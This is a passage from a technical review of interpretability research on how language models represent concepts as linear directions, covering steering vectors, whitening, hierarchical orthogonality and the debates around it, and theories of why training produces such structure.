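At the two highest strengths, the five most likely tokens after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", and "king" was no longer among them. The results for the other texts were less clear. The token "em" is the start of words such as "emperor", and "her" does not fit the sentence about monarchies. The vector made female words more likely even where they were ungrammatical or contradicted the text.

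*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with all 28 pairings of eight European languages. Most pairings had a clear direction, though it was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. The directions for pairings with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal, and departures from orthogonality followed similarities between the languages. For example, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish text, although the two contrasts are separable by definition. Steering shifted the log odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

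*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether whitening helps carry concept directions from one language to another. For 17 models and four language pairs, it compared the rotations that best matched the directions in the two languages with and without whitening. As a control, it also used whitening with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances along random axes. Whitening with the real matrix beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fake one did so in 51.0%. Even if the covariance matrix captures the structure of meaning, whitening with it didn't help with this task.

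Acharya and colleagues also found that differences in mean activations lie mainly along axes where the unembedding vectors vary little. This tendency was stronger than for random directions in 13 of the 17 models. In the four models where they examined steps between unembedding vectors, those steps lay mainly along axes of high variance. One would expect this kind of contrast from the formula Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, which divides the part of γ̄ along each axis by the variance along that axis. The experiments therefore give the theory some indirect support, even though they failed to show a practical benefit from whitening.

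### Odds are not probabilities

The steering theorem covers only the odds within certain pairs of words. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "crown", at (2, 0) in the original coordinates. Adding 3 · (1, 0) to the context raises the score of "crown" from −2 to 4, and its probability from 8% to 85%. The probability of "queen" rather than "king" still rises to 88%, and that of "roi" rather than "king" stays at 12%, as the theorem requires, but the model will now usually produce "crown".

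Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, raise this problem with the earlier approach, which three of the four researchers had developed themselves. Their alternative, dual steering, starts from a probe β and moves the context embedding in small steps Δλ that satisfy

Cov(γ | λ) Δλ = εβ

where ε is a small number. The covariance matrix now weights each token by its current probability, whereas Cov(γ) counts all tokens equally. The solution has the same form as the earlier steering vector, but its direction changes as the model's predictions change. Among all context embeddings with a given probe reading, dual steering aims for the one whose predictions differ least from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

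In one example, Gemma-3-4B continued a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding a probe for third-person verbs shifted much of the probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way. Dual steering moved the probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Across a range of concepts, dual steering also preserved the other predictions better than adding the probe did. But it was compared only with adding the probe itself, so the results don't show how much it improves on adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄.

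### Concepts without word pairs, and earlier layers

The definitions require pairs of single tokens, which excludes many ordinary words. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. The French word "est" has one, but the same token also begins "estuary", which adds noise. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, found that for most models, less than 1% of the dictionary forms in a large multilingual database are single tokens. They extend the framework by representing a word as the ordered sequence of its token vectors, and keep the whitening.

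Other concepts have no suitable pair of words. Nguyen and Leng point out that "The earth is flat" is false without any single word making it so. A pair can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards as well as in sex. Averaging over many pairs should reduce the ambiguity, but it doesn't help when a concept has no suitable pairs. Nguyen and Leng instead average the differences between activations on contrasting texts, after scaling each difference to the same length. For male⇒female and lower case⇒upper case, their vectors shifted the odds of "queen" and "King" in the expected directions on the same 15 texts. Their approach recovers the practical method of differences in means, but it doesn't guarantee that separable concepts stay fixed.

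The restriction to the final layer also matters in practice. The rest of the network transforms a vector added in an earlier layer before it reaches the output, and the transformation depends on the context. Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. Researchers who steer whole behaviours, such as flattery, also usually intervene in the middle layers, where Cov(γ) and the theorems about it may not apply.

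## Categories and hierarchies as vectors and polytopes

Word pairs define male⇒female well, but they don't work for "is an animal", because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. "Table", for example, differs from "dog" in almost every other way too. A single contrast also can't capture a category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the word-pair framework to cover such concepts. It again uses only the final layer, in the whitened coordinates where a concept's probe and its steering vector are the same.

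### Why "is an animal" needs a length

One could get the contrast mammal⇒bird by subtracting a vector for "mammal" from a vector for "bird", but the direction of the result depends on the lengths of the two vectors. If the mammal vector is (1, 1) and the bird vector is (1, −1), the difference is (0, −2). Doubling the mammal vector doesn't change its direction, but the difference becomes (−1, −3), which points in a different direction. This problem doesn't arise when steering with a single contrast, because any positive multiple of that vector has the same direction.

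To fix the lengths, Park and colleagues add a requirement for steering vectors. They associate each category with the set of tokens that belong to it, and one category lies below another if its set is contained in the other's, as "mammal" lies below "animal". As before, adding the animal vector to the context must make animal words more likely and leave separable concepts unchanged. It must now also leave every distinction within the category unchanged. If it made mammals more likely relative to birds, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

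This requirement has a strong consequence. Let u be the animal direction, with length 1, and g(y) the whitened vector of token y.

1. Adding u to the context changes the log odds of "eagle" over "dog" by u · (g(eagle) − g(dog)). This must be zero, so "eagle" and "dog" have the same dot product with u. The same goes for every other pair of animal words.
2. The argument also applies to pairs such as "oak" and "table", so all words outside the category share a single dot product too.
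3. Adding u must favour animals over everything else, so the animals' value is the higher one.
4. Subtracting the same vector from every token vector changes all the scores equally, which leaves the probabilities as they were. One can therefore choose the origin so that the non-animals' value is 0.

The result is what Park and colleagues call the magnitude theorem:

u · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

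where b is a positive number. They take b as the length of the animal vector, so the projection of every animal word ends exactly at the vector's tip. In this idealised picture "cat" is precisely as much an animal as "dog" is. They don't expect training to produce anything so exact, only readings that scatter narrowly around b and 0.

The table gives a toy example with only two distinctions. Each number is the dot product of a word's vector with the vector at the top of the column. Adding the column's vector to the context raises the word's score by the same amount.

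| Words | Word vector | Animal (1, 0) | Mammal (1, 1) | Mammal − animal (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| eagle, parrot | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| oak, table | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises all four animals by the same amount. Adding the mammal vector raises only "dog" and "cat".

### Polytopes and right angles

Once categories have vectors with lengths, Park and colleagues can represent a concept with several values as a polytope, the smallest convex shape that contains all the values' vectors (their convex hull). In the toy example, the concept {mammal, bird} is the line segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1).

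If a model can give the values any combination of probabilities, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. In a triangle with corners for mammal, bird and fish, a movement at right angles to the side that joins mammal and bird can make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the three vectors lay on one line, any movement along it that made fish more likely would also change those odds.

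Park and colleagues' main theorem is that, under their assumptions, a category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between a subcategory's vector and its own. They call this hierarchical orthogonality. In the table, for example, the animal vector (1, 0) is orthogonal to mammal − animal, which is (0, 1). The vector mammal − animal steers between mammals and other animals without affecting words for anything else. The animal vector must not affect that distinction, which makes the two vectors orthogonal in whitened coordinates.

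Similar arguments show that the animal vector is orthogonal to bird − mammal, and that animal − plant is too. Successive refinements are also orthogonal to each other, so the mammal vector is a sum of perpendicular steps:

mammal = organism + (animal − organism) + (mammal − animal)

Each step down the hierarchy makes the concept more specific without changing the more general ones. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses this arrangement as a design rule for image classifiers. The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" themselves also overlap under this arrangement, which complicates any method for finding a separate direction for each concept, such as a sparse autoencoder.

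### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the relation "is a". They included in each category all the words below it, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

They estimated each vector by a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which a category's words vary little but lie far from the rest of the vocabulary:

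u ∝ Cov(g_w)⁺ E(g_w)

Here E(g_w) is the average of the category's word vectors and Cov(g_w)⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of their covariance matrix, which replaces the ordinary inverse when there are fewer words than dimensions. The length is the average projection of the word vectors onto u. The plain average of the word vectors also works as an estimate, but the readings vary more.

For each category, they fitted the vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. The held-out words' projections onto the vector were close to its full length, and those of random words were close to 0, as the magnitude theorem requires. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out projections fell to about 0. The vectors therefore capture something that words in a category share.

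The next table shows how the log odds between pairs of words change when a parent contrast, scaled to length 1, is added to the context. The figures after ± are standard deviations over all word pairs.

| Vector added | Change for its own word pairs | Contrast within one side | Change for those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
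| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 makes an animal word about 170 times as likely relative to a plant word, while the average odds between mammals and reptiles barely change. The theory requires the odds to stay the same for every mammal-reptile pair, but with a standard deviation of 1.22, they often change by a factor of three or more in either direction. The figures depend only on dot products between the vectors and the words, regardless of context, and the vectors for this table were fitted to all the words. The table therefore describes how the vocabulary is arranged and provides little evidence about how steering would affect generated text.

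Finally, Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent vector and child − parent, which should be 0. It was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, and the results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. With the ordinary dot product instead of the causal one, the cosines were clearly nonzero.

### Nonsense categories and shuffled words

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* extends its objection about whitening to these results. The critics applied the same code to five made-up categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and simplices. They also found this geometry for animal categories when they used random token vectors.

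Marinov and colleagues report that four languages of one family form a simplex, in this case a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the direction for the family. The tetrahedron itself is weak evidence, because almost any four vectors form one in a space of 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma-2B's. They also find that distances within these simplices reflect how similar the languages are, which is more informative.

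For the right angles, the critics give an example with six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and say that a is the only "lant" among the bleggs. The blegg vector must have the same dot product with a, b and c and none with the others, and its length must match their projection onto it. The vector (a + b + c)/3 meets both conditions. The lant vector is simply a, so

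blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The categories are meaningless, yet they satisfy hierarchical orthogonality exactly. (The critics wrote the blegg vector as a + b + c, which has the wrong length and gives 1 − 3 = −2, but their point still holds when this is corrected.)

The example works because every lant is also a blegg. Suppose a parent category has N words with orthogonal vectors of length 1, and each category is represented by the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the parent vector with itself is 1/N, and so is its dot product with the vector of any child category whose words all belong to the parent. The difference between the child and parent vectors is therefore orthogonal to the parent vector, whatever the words mean. Gemma-2B's roughly 256,000 token vectors can't all be orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that space are nearly orthogonal,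 with typical cosines of about ±0.02.

The critics also plotted words for joy against the vectors for "sadness" and for emotions in general, and objected that opposites should not look orthogonal. This objection is weaker, because the plot contained no vector for joy. Estimating one from the critics' word lists gives a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy, which is far from orthogonal.

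In one of several controls added to the published version of their paper, Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. High dimensionality alone therefore can't explain the original near-zero cosine. In high dimensions, two unrelated vectors of equal length are nearly orthogonal, but their difference has a cosine of about −0.71 with the vector subtracted.

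This control doesn't address the "blegg" objection, because a random parent doesn't contain the child's words. Shuffling the token vectors among the words tests the objection directly, because it makes every category meaningless while keeping each child's words among its parent's. The shuffled vectors still gave cosines near 0, as the critics' argument implies. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the words used for a child were no longer all among those used for its parent. The real vectors stayed close to orthogonal, while the cosines for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2.

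We would expect a value of about −0.2 if the words had nothing in common. If the word vectors are orthogonal and the parent has r times as many words as the child, averaging over independent 70% samples gives a cosine of about −0.3/√(r − 0.4), which is −0.24 for r = 2 and −0.19 for r = 3. In real categories, the words missing from a sample resemble the words in it, so leaving them out matters much less.

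The exchange leaves a narrower claim than the original. The split-sample result is evidence about meaning, but simplices are not, and neither are right angles measured on complete word lists. The split-sample result has a simple interpretation. If each category vector is the average of its words' vectors, child − parent is orthogonal to the parent exactly when the child's words have the same average projection onto the parent vector as the parent's words do. This means that mammals are on average about as strongly "animal" as animals in general, including mammals that weren't used to estimate the animal vector.

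### Word co-occurrence as an explanation

Park and colleagues derived the geometry from what a good steering vector ought to do. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived it from how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, they compare the probability P_ij of finding them close together with the probability expected by chance, P_i P_j:

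M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

This number tends to be higher the closer two words are in WordNet. In an example with seven words for organisms, the fitted curve falls by a factor of about 3.4 with each step along the tree, so the number is higher for "bird" and "animal" than for "bird" and "fish", and lower still for "bird" and "flower".

The leading eigenvectors of the matrix M approximately determine word2vec vectors, and each eigenvector assigns a number to every word. If M depends only on distance in a symmetric tree, swapping the plant half with the animal half leaves M unchanged. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one either treats the two halves alike or gives them opposite signs. Nava and Wyart prove that eigenvectors for broader splits come before those for finer ones. The first eigenvector gives every word the same sign, the second separates plants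 from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

They compared these predictions with trees of 15 words drawn from many parts of WordNet. For both word2vec vectors and the token vectors of Gemma-2B, the leading eigenvectors matched the predictions much better than with the words shuffled. They then repeated the split-sample test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve and the WordNet distances. The cosines between parent and child − parent were again close to 0, though not exactly 0, while random parents gave very different values.

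The right angles are therefore real, but they are not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for handling hierarchies, or that training arranged the vectors to make steering clean. A model could still use an arrangement that comes from word statistics. Nava and Wyart conclude that function does not drive the arrangement, but they do not establish this for language models. Their theory covers word2vec but not the training of transformers, and it leaves out ambiguous words.

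Other work suggests that co-occurrence doesn't account for everything models have in common. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 300 words in the same short prompts and compared how 23 models arranged them relative to one another. The models' arrangements were more similar to each other than to those of word2vec or GloVe, and the gap widened in later layers. Scrambling the prompts reduced the similarity between models. The study concerns similarity between words in general rather than hierarchy. Also, word2vec and GloVe capture only simple statistics, so richer statistics of the training text might still explain the remaining similarity.

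Hu and colleagues also question whether a concept has one fixed vector. They replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the feelings a word evokes, and recorded how the activation for each of about 1,000 words moved. The most common direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. But the similarities between words' movements were partly shared across models, so the movements in one model helped to predict those in another.

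In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found stronger agreement for the steps between concepts. They represented each concept by the average of its members, whitened the activations of 44 vision and language models, and aligned each pair of models using only a rotation or reflection. The step from "cat" to "dog" in one language model had an average cosine of 0.91 with the same step in another. The average was 0.49 between vision and language models.

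The cosine between parent and child − parent was about 0 at every layer, which extends the finding beyond the final layer. With random parents it was −0.71, the value for unrelated vectors of equal length. The vectors from a parent to two of its children had a cosine of −0.30, so siblings differ from their parent in partly opposite ways. But the comparison with random parents does not answer the "blegg" objection, because averaging alone can produce the zeros if the child's members are also members of the parent.

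### Longer names and inner layers

Most names take several tokens and so have no token vector of their own. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchical relations involving names, such as "Babe Ruth" being a baseball player or "Tokyo" being part of Japan. Its method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, uses activations from the model's inner layers.

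In a text such as "Tokyo is part of", the method takes the activation s at the end of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer and the activation o for "Japan" in a later one. It approximates the model's computation of o from s by a linear map, o ≈ Ws + b, where W is the average, over training examples, of the derivatives of o with respect to s. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction in the earlier layer that stands for "part of Japan".

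Sakata and colleagues used five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only facts the models had already learned, and tested the map on branches of the hierarchy they had not used to fit it. For places, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. To read a parent, they chose the direction with the largest dot product. To steer, they subtracted the old parent's direction and added a new parent's, and counted a success if the new parent became more likely than the old one. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B.

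| Source of the directions | Correct parent read | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 40% | 16% |
| Trained linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 75% | 56% |

Steering with random directions of the same length worked only 0.14% of the time. Accurate reading didn't guarantee successful steering. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method read the right parent 80% of the time but steered successfully only 12% of the time. A map fitted to one domain could often read parents in another but rarely steer there, so the directions that affect the output seem to differ between domains.

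A further experiment tested whether changing a direct parent also changes the levels above it. In one successful edit, changing the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also changed its region from Western Asia to Northern Africa and its continent from Asia to Africa. Across all such edits to places in Llama 3.1 8B, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the old and new parents shared an ancestor, the model still preferred that ancestor in 85% of cases. The levels are evidently connected, but the continent often changed when the country did not, so the edit does not work simply by changing the parent, which then changes the levels above. None of these experiments tests hierarchical orthogonality, because a parent can be read and steered even if the vectors are not at right angles.

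The orthogonality failed in a test on mathematical concepts. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied concepts such as "group" and "ring", whose definitions settle which concept includes which. The vectors were differences in means, computed from generated texts about each concept in four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Texts about one structure scored higher on another structure's vector when the two were closer in the hierarchy. But at equal distances, they scored no higher on a structure that included their own than on an unrelated one, and the vectors didn't show which of two related structures was more general. Simple word statistics of the same texts did equally well. Using the estimator of Park and colleagues didn't help, and the vectors for parent and child − parent were not orthogonal.

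The models did represent the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements that an object is, or is not, an instance of some structure, and tested it on structures absent from its training data. Each test paired a true statement with a near miss, such as the claim that the permutations of three objects form an abelian group (they form a group, but the order of operations matters). The probe ranked the true statement higher about 85% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Differences in means also worked much better when computed from activations at the object's name in questions such as "Is x a group?" So inclusion was linearly readable, but averaging over texts about a concept was the wrong way to find it.

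### Concepts as regions

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a representation that has inclusion built in. Instead of giving "bird" its own vector, it defines the concept by attributes such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs". Each attribute m has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and the objects that have the attribute are those with

v · d_m ≥ τ_m

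where v is the object's vector. This condition picks out everything on one side of a flat boundary, a region known as a half-space. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding the attribute "can hunt" to those of "bird" cuts the region down to birds of prey, so a more specific concept lies inside a more general one.

Two concepts then have a "meet", which requires the attributes of both, and a "join", the most specific concept that covers both. A collection in which every pair has a meet and a join is a lattice. Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds produce a lattice. But any table of yes-or-no answers about which objects have which attributes produces one, even a random table, so the proof by itself doesn't show anything about language models.

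The evidence must come from how well the half-spaces match real attributes. Xiong had GPT-4o label the attributes of WordNet concepts in five domains, then fitted directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The directions recovered the labels with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 70% to 83%, against 45% to 50% for random directions. Comparing the attributes of two concepts also predicted whether one was a kind of the other, with F1 scores of 57% to 77%. Results were generally better for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition.

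These scores make the joins and meets look more convincing than they were. The join of "sparrow" and "robin" gave sensible general terms such as "avian" and "songbird", but the top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" were "horse", "pony" and "stallion", none of which is a kind of zebra.

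## Why training might produce linear representations

A language model's training objective isn't defined in terms of concepts or directions, so if the model learns to represent concepts as directions, something else must explain why. The best-developed explanation starts from the final layer.

### The argument from the output layer

The argument has four premises.

1. The output layer uses the context embedding λ only through dot products with the token vectors γ(y). The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of their odds.
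2. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. When several tokens can follow a context, this average is lowest if the model's odds match the real ones.
3. If two concepts vary independently in a context, their odds multiply, so the logarithms add.
4. Where many solutions fit the data, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, tends towards a simple one.

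Suppose that after some text "queen" is a third as likely as "king", and "roi" a ninth as likely. If sex and language are independent there, "reine" is a twenty-seventh as likely as "king". The scores of "queen", "roi" and "reine" are then 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 below that of "king". The step from "roi" to "reine" has the same dot product with λ as the step from "king" to "queen", so

λ · [γ(reine) − γ(roi) − γ(queen) + γ(king)] = 0

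The odds may differ between contexts, but the equation holds in every context where the two concepts are independent. If the embeddings of those contexts span the whole space, the expression in brackets must be zero, so the two steps are equal.

The first three premises therefore give parallel steps in an ideal model. But real concepts often depend on each other, and many contexts make a word almost impossible. After "She became the", the odds of "king" over "queen" are close to zero, where the logarithm is undefined. The fourth premise deals with these cases. The whole argument covers only concepts that affect the next token.

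### A model with hidden concepts

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) put this reasoning into a mathematical model. The model describes language using a set of yes-or-no concepts. Each token stands for one combination of their values, and each context determines some of the values and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word refers to a royal person, but not whether that person is male or female. The network consists of two lookup tables, one with a freely adjustable vector for every context and the other with one for every token, so its architecture does not bias it towards representing concepts as directions.

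Their first theorem concerns contexts that don't determine a concept's value. If the log odds between the concept's two values are the same in all these contexts, as they are for independent concepts, the steps for that concept are parallel. (The theorem doesn't cover any part of a step outside the span of these contexts' vectors.) If the concept depends directly on k others, its steps may fill a subspace of up to 2ᵏ dimensions, or eight for k = 3, instead of sharing one direction.

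The second theorem covers contexts that settle the concept. Let Δ be the step from "king" to "queen", w₁ a context that requires a female word and w₀ one that requires a male word. The loss is

exp(−Δ · w₁) + exp(Δ · w₀)

The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps making Δ longer. Take w₁ = (1, 1) and w₀ = (−1, 1). Lengthening Δ along either (1, 0) or (2, 1) would drive the loss towards zero. But each step of gradient descent adds some of w₁ and subtracts some of w₀, each in proportion to its remaining error. If Δ leans towards w₁, the error for w₀ is larger, so the next steps push Δ back. In the limit Δ points along (1, 0), the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smaller of Δ · w₁ and −Δ · w₀ as large as possible for a given length. The step from "actor" to "actress" is trained on the same two contexts, so it ends up pointing the same way, whether or not the concepts are independent.

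If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, w₁ − w₀ also becomes parallel to Δ, so a concept's probe and its steering vector coincide under the ordinary dot product. Jiang and colleagues show that, in a model with the right odds, this also makes the steps for unrelated concepts orthogonal. That could explain why the ordinary dot product worked fairly well in LLaMA-2 even though the objective doesn't favour any particular angles. It doesn't explain why the same dot product failed in Gemma-2B.

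These gradient-descent proofs cover a small part of the training problem, in which each context determines only one concept. In an example with three concepts, a model trained only on contexts that determine the first two together gave the second concept one direction when the first was true and another when it was false. After training on the full range of contexts, the second concept's direction no longer depended on the first. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises a related result by Christos Thrampoulidis for linear models with fixed context embeddings. In these models, gradient descent matches the log odds among the tokens that can follow a context, while the weights also grow along a direction that separates those tokens from the rest.

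### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues then trained the lookup tables on data from randomly generated networks of concepts, most of them with dependencies. The model had to fill in hidden entries in lists of concept values. The table gives the average cosine between steps for the same concept.

| Training data | Token steps | Context steps | Token and context steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, all contexts and combinations | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
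| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden entries | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts and combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some contexts and combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

Linear structure appeared even when the concepts were not independent. Cosines were still above 0.9 for three to seven concepts when plain gradient descent was replaced with Adam, a common optimiser for language models. The last two rows are closer to natural language, where most combinations of concepts have no word of their own. The context steps in those rows are much less consistent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that too little training may be partly responsible.

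A test in LLaMA-2 compared context steps with token steps. For translated sentences from books, the French–Spanish context step aligned best with the French–Spanish token step and with those for related language pairs. The test also used pairs of sentences such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy". Matching context and token steps had an average cosine of 0.042, against 0.011 for mismatched ones. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.016, so the matching steps are barely aligned, whereas the simulations had suggested cosines near 1.

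### The course of training

The second premise assumes that a context can recur with different next tokens, but long contexts almost never recur. The prediction that best fits the training data then gives 100% probability to the one token that followed, so there are no odds to match. When labels are equally common, the theory of neural collapse predicts that their vectors end up equally far apart and so don't reflect the concepts the labels share.

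Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with small transformers and artificial languages. In one language, an input such as "768 dark_red small_circle" always had the label "red_circle". The language had 800 inputs and eight labels, which combined two colours with four shapes. Early in training, the dot product between two inputs' final vectors roughly followed the number of attributes they shared, as expected if the network added a colour vector to a shape vector. By 10,000 passes through the data, the final vectors in the largest models had moved towards equal spacing, though the shared structure could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

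Large language models are usually trained on most of their data only a few times, so complete collapse is probably not a practical concern. But the finding suggests that some of the linear structure comes from the path training takes, and that minimising the loss completely could destroy it.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied this path mathematically. They measured the cosine α between the step from circle to square among red objects and the same step among blue ones. Jiang and colleagues' theorem has such cosines approach 1. In an image network that Yang and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, α rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. For a two-layer linear network trained with squared error, they derived the final value:

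α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ compares the part of the input data specific to combinations of colour and shape with the part that depends on shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the training targets. If either is 0, the steps become parallel. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. When the data favour shape over combinations and the initial weights are very small, α can stay close to 1 for a long time before falling to its final value, so a researcher might mistake a temporary alignment for a permanent one.

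### How often the model sees a fact

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why some relations are linear and others are not. They took 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, and dropped one from the analysis. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subjects ("Miles Davis") to objects ("trumpet") using eight examples. Sakata and colleagues later adapted essentially the same method to hierarchies.

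They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's activation, to make the model give the answer for another subject, such as "guitar". They considered a relation almost perfectly linear if this worked more than 90% of the time. They studied OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points in training.

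The average success rate passed 90% once subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Success correlated more strongly with these co-occurrence counts (0.82) than with counts of the subject (0.66) or object (0.59) alone. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell.

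Some rarer relations were also linear, so the thresholds are not strict. Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, so the results do not prove that frequency causes linearity. Their clearest exception is the relation between a star and its constellation. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. The model evidently recalls many of these facts without a single linear map that covers them all.

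### What models with the same output share

Parallel steps stay parallel under the coordinate changes, described earlier, that leave a model's probabilities unchanged. But if models with the same probabilities could differ by more than these coordinate changes, the probabilities alone would not explain linear structure. Marconato and colleagues worked out when such differences can occur.

If two models agree on every probability, the dot product of any context embedding with any token step is the same in both. Suppose also that the context embeddings and the token steps each span the whole space, which is called the diversity condition. If the two models' vectors have the same number of entries, their context embeddings and token steps can then differ only by a linear change of coordinates, so either both models have parallel steps or neither does.

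Marconato and colleagues also proved a version without the diversity condition, for models whose vectors may differ in size. Suppose the context embeddings have three entries, but every token step has a zero in the third. The third entry never affects the odds, so a model could store anything there, however nonlinear. A linear map has to relate the models only in the part of the space that affects the odds. Linear properties in this part still hold in all the models or in none. One such property might be that the log odds of "yes" over "no", after a text and the question "Is the text written in English?", are a weighted sum of the entries of the embedding for the text alone.

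Parallel steps also have to carry over between models only in the part of the vectors that affects the odds. But researchers often see parallel steps in plots of the full vectors. Marconato and colleagues take this as a sign that another factor, such as the architecture, the training algorithm or the chosen number of dimensions, limits which models training produces.

The theorem doesn't show that the probabilities of natural text give rise to linear structure. It also requires the models' probabilities to be exactly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is not enough. If the correct token's score is far above all the others, rearranging the wrong tokens' vectors hardly changes the probabilities but can leave the two models' embeddings far from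 linearly related. The paper also found substantial differences of this kind between image classifiers with similar accuracy. In its experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Some continuations never occur in real text, but softmax always gives them some probability, so no model can match real text exactly. Jiang and colleagues' second theorem concerns the near-zero probabilities that models give these continuations, where the choice of training algorithm can still make a difference.

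### Inner layers

An activation halfway through a transformer passes through the remaining layers, which are nonlinear, before it reaches the output layer. John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* rejects the common inference that, because the residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, features in it should still add up.

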